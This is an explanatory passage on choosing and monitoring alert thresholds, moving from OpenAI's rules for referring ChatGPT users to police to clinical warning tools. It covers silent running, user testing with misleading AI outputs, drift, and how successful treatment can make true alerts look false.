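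OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a further stage between the first human review and notifying the police. Trained staff first assess each flag in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. A small number of cases then go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

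In October, OpenAI announced milder responses as well. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. These responses can have lower thresholds because a mistake harms the user much less than a police visit would.

The main arguments for **a strict referral threshold** are privacy and the harm of a wrong referral. In Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, OpenAI argues that over-enforcement can distress a young person and their family, for example if police arrive unannounced. O'Leary also stresses the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. People who fear a referral may stop describing violent thoughts to a system that could direct them to help.

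Because attacks are rare, even a very accurate process would produce many wrong referrals. Suppose 100 of every 100 million users are planning an attack, and the process refers 90 of them but also one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would make about 10,000 wrong referrals, or about 111 for each correct one.

**The case for a lenient threshold** is that a miss can result in many deaths, while a referral may lead only to a check. Someone who would accept 1,000 wrong referrals to stop one attack would consider 111 a good rate. A rule that requires explicit, imminent plans will also miss people who reveal only part of what they intend.

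OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to DW. The province has since sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence was. It is also uncertain whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack the following February.

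The result of a referral can be hard to classify even afterwards, as a case in Brazil shows. *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (InternetUA, 2026), which reprints BBC reporting, describes a farmer whose messages to ChatGPT, according to police, revealed a plan to kill his eight-year-old son by 20 June. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which informed Brazil, and police arrested him on 19 June. They found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances, and a police chief said everything in the tip had proved correct.

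The man denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody, and prosecutors had not charged him when the BBC published its report in September. Depending on whether the police or the lawyer is right, the referral may have saved a child or led to an innocent man's detention.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges (*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). So nobody outside the company can tell how much the new criteria increased referrals or what share of them were justified. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

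## Testing the threshold with users and watching it in service

The thresholds in the running example are based on past data and assumptions about how people will respond. A team can test both before anyone depends on the tool, starting with the steps that put nobody at risk.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tool silently on live data | Missing inputs, alert volume and accuracy on local cases | How people respond to alerts |
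| Replay other thresholds on the recorded scores | Alerts, misses and lead time at each threshold | Changes in behaviour that a new threshold would cause |
| Test with users on prepared cases | Joint performance, including when the tool is wrong | Behaviour over months of ordinary work |
| Launch in stages | Response rates, workload and, with a comparison group, outcomes | Problems that develop later |
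| Monitor | Changes in alerts, events and misses | What would have happened without the alerts |

### Silent running and replay

During silent running, also called shadow mode, the tool scores live cases but the people handling them don't see its output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes silent running as a way to measure accuracy and alert volume on local patients and to compare groups. It stresses that silent running cannot show whether outcomes improve once staff act on the alerts.

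Live data can differ unexpectedly from test data. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in silent running, no better than chance, so no threshold could have made it useful. The silent data differed from the development data in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After the developers dealt with these problems, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent data. More recently, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British team that ran X-ray software in shadow mode and used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

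The results of silent running are also worth keeping as a baseline, because once people start seeing the tool's alerts, those alerts will influence its accuracy figures. In the running example, one month contains 400 events, enough to measure sensitivity to within about five percentage points.

The team replays a threshold by applying it to recorded scores and counting the alerts it would have produced. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* did this with 2,025 blood pressure alerts from patients monitored at home. Raising the diastolic threshold by 5 mmHg would have cut alerts by 47%, and raising the systolic threshold by 10 mmHg would have cut them by 54%. The forecast assumes that staff would handle the remaining alerts as before. A replay that uses only past alerts can test only stricter thresholds, so the tool should record every score.

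The same programme reviewed the 25 patients who set off the most alerts and made changes for 13 of them. Only three needed a different threshold. Another three needed better instructions for measuring their blood pressure, and seven returned to ordinary care because they lacked the digital skills or couldn't keep to the measuring schedule. It makes sense to look for problems like these before moving the threshold for everyone.

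### Testing users with misleading outputs

A tool's mistakes can lead people to misjudge cases they would have judged correctly alone. Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, measured this in a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases in a simulated remote monitoring task. Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10, and performed well if they rated emergencies high and other patients low.

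Participants all saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, and with both.

The researchers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants performed 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives rounder figures, a gain of 50–60% and a loss of over 100%.

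A loss can exceed 100% because the measure is how much higher participants rated emergencies than patients who were in no danger. Suppose that without AI the difference was 3 points on average. A gain of 60% would widen it to 4.8 points, and a loss of 100% would reduce it to zero. With a loss of 120%, participants would rate emergencies 0.6 points lower than the other patients.

The notes did not protect people from a bad prediction, even when the highlighted data contradicted it. Rayo attributes this to the solid red bar that displayed the prediction, which drew attention away from everything else on the screen. Notes without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect. Participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, so they did not reliably make up for the algorithm's errors, even though they handled some of those cases easily on their own.

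An average would have hidden this. The midpoints of the two ranges are a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If nine in ten predictions were very good and one in ten was very misleading, average performance would be about 43% better than without AI, even though people would do worse than guessing on a tenth of the cases. If those cases included most of the patients whom staff would otherwise have saved, the tool could do net harm.

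The study is a limited guide to setting thresholds. It used percentages instead of alerts, and its participants, nearly all of them students, rated ten cases rather than working a shift. But it was much larger than the team's earlier studies, most of which had 20 to 30 participants, and the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

The researchers conclude that testers must include cases in which the tool does well, does moderately and fails, and must report the results for each kind separately. An alerting tool does well when it alerts on clear events and stays silent on clear non-events. The moderate cases are those with scores close to the threshold. The tool fails when it stays silent about patients who are obviously ill or alerts about patients who are obviously well, and the test should include some of these failures in cases that people judge correctly without help.

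A random sample of cases will contain too few true alerts, false alerts and misses. At c = 1, the setting that fits the nurses' budget in the running example, 100 random cases would include about two of each, along with 94 correct silences. A team could instead prepare 30 cases of each of the four kinds and weight the results as it would for a joint performance curve. It should repeat the test at each candidate threshold, because a stricter threshold produces fewer false alerts but more misses.

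### Launching in stages

The team has to compare wards or periods with and without the alerts to find out whether patients do better, because prepared cases cannot show this. Poursoltan and colleagues prefer random assignment. Where that isn't feasible, they suggest alternatives such as a staggered launch, in which sites start at different times, or regression discontinuity.

Regression discontinuity suits alert thresholds well. It compares cases just above the threshold with cases just below it, which are nearly alike except that only the first group set off an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the alert is the likely reason. The result applies to borderline cases, which are the ones a small change in the threshold would affect. The method needs many cases near the threshold, and it fails if some other response starts at the same score.

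Evaluators can use a staged launch to compare thresholds only if sites use different ones. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a staged launch in South Korean hospitals that all used an alert threshold of 90. Evaluators can use that design to compare the tool with ordinary care, but not to compare a threshold of 90 with one of 80 or 95.

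Before-and-after comparisons are more common and can easily mislead. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* followed 445 patients with implanted heart monitors before and after their clinics switched on an AI filter for alerts. Staff reviewed 4,261 alerts before the change and 2,509 after it, a fall of 41%. But the filter suppressed only 1,007 alerts in the second period, so staff would have had 3,516 to review without it. The filter therefore removed 29% of that period's alerts, and the rest of the fall had some other cause. These counts also don't show how many of the suppressed alerts were true.

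A high response rate can also make alerts look more informative than they are. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System (E-MEWS)* describes an obstetric unit that tightened its alert rules after an audit. Single abnormal signs had set off too many alerts, some of them from faulty measurements, so the unit began to require at least two abnormal signs and 30 minutes between alerts. In data from 2019 and 2020, nurses acknowledged more than 99% of 2,643 alerts. But in 52% of cases they recorded that a doctor already knew and treatment was under way, and in only 28% that they would notify a doctor.

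*Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* reported that technicians dismissed about half of the alerts from wearable sensors before they reached a nurse. Managers and frontline nurses then reviewed the thresholds together. Such a review should also check whether any dismissed alerts were for real events, since the technician may have been wrong.

*Impact of revised criteria set on electronic early‐warning infection alerts* (Michaels, Stanaj and colleagues, 2024) describes a New York pilot of sepsis alerts during childbirth, with a heart rate threshold of 120 beats a minute chosen using simulations. The researchers compared alert rates in the eight months before and the eight months after the change. To check for misses, they also reviewed the records of patients diagnosed with sepsis and identified those who had no alert beforehand. The two periods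 covered different seasons, and a comparison with hospitals that didn't make the change would have helped to correct for this.

There is still little evidence on which thresholds lead to better outcomes in service. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of wearable monitors on hospital wards. Many reports did not fully describe the alarm settings or what staff did after an alert, and the effects on serious outcomes were inconsistent. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of how clinical AI performs or how hospitals oversee it after development, and few of those monitored a tool in live use. A team that changes a threshold should therefore expect to gather its own evidence.

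### What a falling PPV can mean

Suppose the example tool goes into service at c = 1, and some months later fewer of its alerts are followed by an event. The table shows four possible reasons.

| What has changed | Alerts a month | Alerts followed by an event | Apparent PPV | Events without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 418 | 200 | 48% | 200 |
| Events have become half as common | 323 | 100 | 31% | 100 |
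| All scores have risen by 0.2 standard deviations | 577 | 232 | 40% | 168 |
| Events have become harder to recognise (d′ of 1.5) | 341 | 123 | 36% | 277 |
| Staff prevent half of the events that the tool flags | 418 | 100 | 24% | 200 |

The apparent PPV is lowest when the tool is helping most. To distinguish this from other causes of a low apparent PPV, the team also needs the number of alerts and the number of events that occurred without an alert.

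The middle three rows are examples of drift, a change over time in the cases, the scores or the relationship between them. A team can detect some drift from alert counts before any outcomes are known. If cases were independent, the monthly count would rarely fall outside about 360 to 480 by chance alone. But real alerts cluster, so a team should base its limits on the variation it saw in silent running.

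The remedy depends on the kind of drift. If all the scores have shifted, the team should look for a changed input, such as a new laboratory machine, and correct it or recalibrate the tool. If events have become rarer, the team should recalibrate on recent cases and recalculate the threshold. If d′ has fallen, the team has to improve the model or consider withdrawing it.

### When successful treatment looks like a false alert

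The last row of the table shows a different problem. A nurse answers an alert, the patient gets fluids and antibiotics, and the predicted crisis doesn't happen. The record then shows an alert without an event, which looks like a false alarm. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that models paired with the most effective treatments may appear to be the least accurate, and that clinicians may stop trusting them as a result.

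The opposite can happen if a prediction leads people to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a survival chance below 10% for a group of patients with lung failure, so doctors don't offer them a machine that could keep them alive. More of them die, which seems to confirm the prediction. If developers retrain the model on these deaths, it will predict even lower chances of survival.

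*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated how much successful treatment can distort a tool's measured performance. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed PPV by about 65%. NPV was unaffected, because alerts do not change the outcomes of patients who never trigger one.

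Their correction adds the prevented events back. In terms of monthly counts, it amounts to

true PPV = (alerts followed by an event + events prevented) / alerts

true sensitivity = 1 − events without an alert / (events observed + events prevented)

The number of events prevented is the number of patients treated only because of the tool, multiplied by the average reduction in their risk. If staff treat all 418 flagged patients, none of whom they would otherwise have treated, and treatment lowers their risk by 24 percentage points on average, they prevent about 100 events. The PPV is then (100 + 100) / 418, or 48%, and the sensitivity is 1 − 200 / (300 + 100), or 50%. Both match the values from before the launch.

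Estimating how well the treatment works is hard because it requires data on everything that influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit tools that rescore patients every few minutes.

Withholding some alerts at random avoids the need for that estimate, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it may put patients at risk once staff rely on the tool. In the running example, measuring the PPV to within five points would require about 380 withheld alerts. If the team withheld one alert in ten, collecting them would take about nine months, and about 90 patients would suffer an event that staff could have prevented. Random withholding is easier to defend during a staged launch, when nobody knows yet whether the alerts help and some wards don't have them anyway.

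If the apparent PPV of 24% isn't corrected, a team may raise the threshold in response and miss events that staff had been preventing. Before raising it, the team should check whether people are acting on the alerts and whether serious outcomes have become rarer.

### Counting misses by checking silences

Staff discover false alerts when they investigate them, but when the tool gives no alert, they investigate only if something visibly goes wrong, so some misses may go unrecorded. If staff recorded only 120 of the example tool's 200 misses, its sensitivity would appear to be 63% instead of 50%.

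One remedy is to start from known events and check whether an alert preceded them. In *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025) examined every unplanned transfer of an adult from a ward to intensive care at a Norwegian hospital over a year, and checked whether the patient's NEWS had reached five beforehand. This method finds serious misses efficiently, but it cannot find events that nobody recognised.

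To find missed events, someone has to review a random sample of cases where the tool raised no alert. *Early Neurological Deterioration following acute stroke* used this check on a manual review of hospital records. The researchers rechecked 100 random cases in which the first review had found no deterioration, and found no missed episodes.

If a review of 100 silences finds no misses, up to about 3% of all silences could still be misses. For the example tool, which has 9,582 silences a month, that would be up to about 280 misses a month. Reviewing 100 silences every month for a year would give an estimate of 200 misses a month, give or take about 80. At 20 minutes a case, the reviews would take 33 hours a month.

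Reviewing more cases from just below the threshold shows what a more lenient threshold would gain. About 15% of the cases scoring between 0.5 and 1 are events, compared with 2% of all silences, so 100 reviews there would find about 15 misses. But 123 of the 200 misses have lower scores, so the team must sample those cases too and weight each group by its size. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* used such a weighted sample to check an emergency department alert. The alert's designers had chosen a strict threshold to limit interruptions, and added simple rules to catch some of the patients below it, such as those who had received an overdose antidote before arrival.

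Reviewers make mistakes too. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human reviewers extracted quality measures from hospital records, and the human was wrong in nearly half of the disagreements. A second reviewer should therefore settle doubtful cases, ideally without seeing the tool's score.

### Users who do not notice that a tool has become worse

A team might hope that staff will complain if the tool gets worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on how much worse an aid must become before people report it. Sixty participants inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially 75% or 90% reliable. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked each output and pressed a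 button if they thought the aid had become worse.

After 100 trials, half of the participants reported a problem when the aid's accuracy had fallen by 4.6 percentage points if it had started at 90%, but by only 2.5 points if it had started at 75%. After 60 trials, the figures were 7.1 and 6.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A fall from 90% to 85% increases errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% increases them by a fifth, so one would expect the first to be easier to notice. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record leads people to dismiss early errors as bad luck.

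Part of the difference comes from false reports, because people were more likely to report a decline in the 75% aid whether or not it had changed. The fitted curves imply that a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline in the 75% aid when there was none, compared with 9% for the 90% aid.

Real users are likely to do worse than these participants, who knew that the aid might deteriorate and could check every output. In the running example, ten nurses share the alerts, so each would need more than two months to see 100 of them and would rarely learn about the misses. Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise the aid's recent performance. The team could do this with a monthly message giving the latest share of true alerts, corrected for prevented events. The team should treat complaints as useful evidence, but a lack of complaints doesn't prove that the tool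 still works.

### A record for each threshold

El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring led to action more readily when an organisation had linked it to ways of correcting problems. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends deciding in advance how to investigate drift, recalibrate a model and return to an earlier version. It also advises suspending a tool if a required input is unavailable or performance falls outside preset limits. A short record can list these decisions and the reasons for the threshold, as in the illustrative entries below.

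| Item | Entry for the example tool |
|---|---|
| Threshold and version | c = 1, model version 3, in use since 1 March |
| Event definition | Cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours of the score |
| Cost ratio | One miss is as bad as 12 false alerts; the threshold implies 3.2 because staff time is short |
| Alert budget | 450 a month; 418 expected |
| Group results | Group A: sensitivity 50%, PPV 58%. Group B: sensitivity 50%, PPV 31% |
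| Joint results | Staff act on 200 events and take 181 false actions a month; net benefit 185 per 10,000 cases |
| Results with misleading outputs | Share of correct decisions with and without the tool, listed separately for false alerts and misses |
| Owner | A named senior nurse with authority to switch the tool off |
| Triggers for a review | Fewer than 360 or more than 480 alerts in a month; known misses 20% above the baseline; a change in staffing, inputs or model; otherwise every six months |
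| Triggers for a switch-off | A required input is missing; joint results fall below those of staff without the tool |
| Fallback | Routine checks by nurses, with enough staff on call to do them |

The fallback matters because a team with no other way to find events will hesitate to switch off a failing tool. When the threshold changes, the owner should start a new record and keep the old one, so anyone comparing the two periods can see whether the event definition, the staffing or the model also changed.
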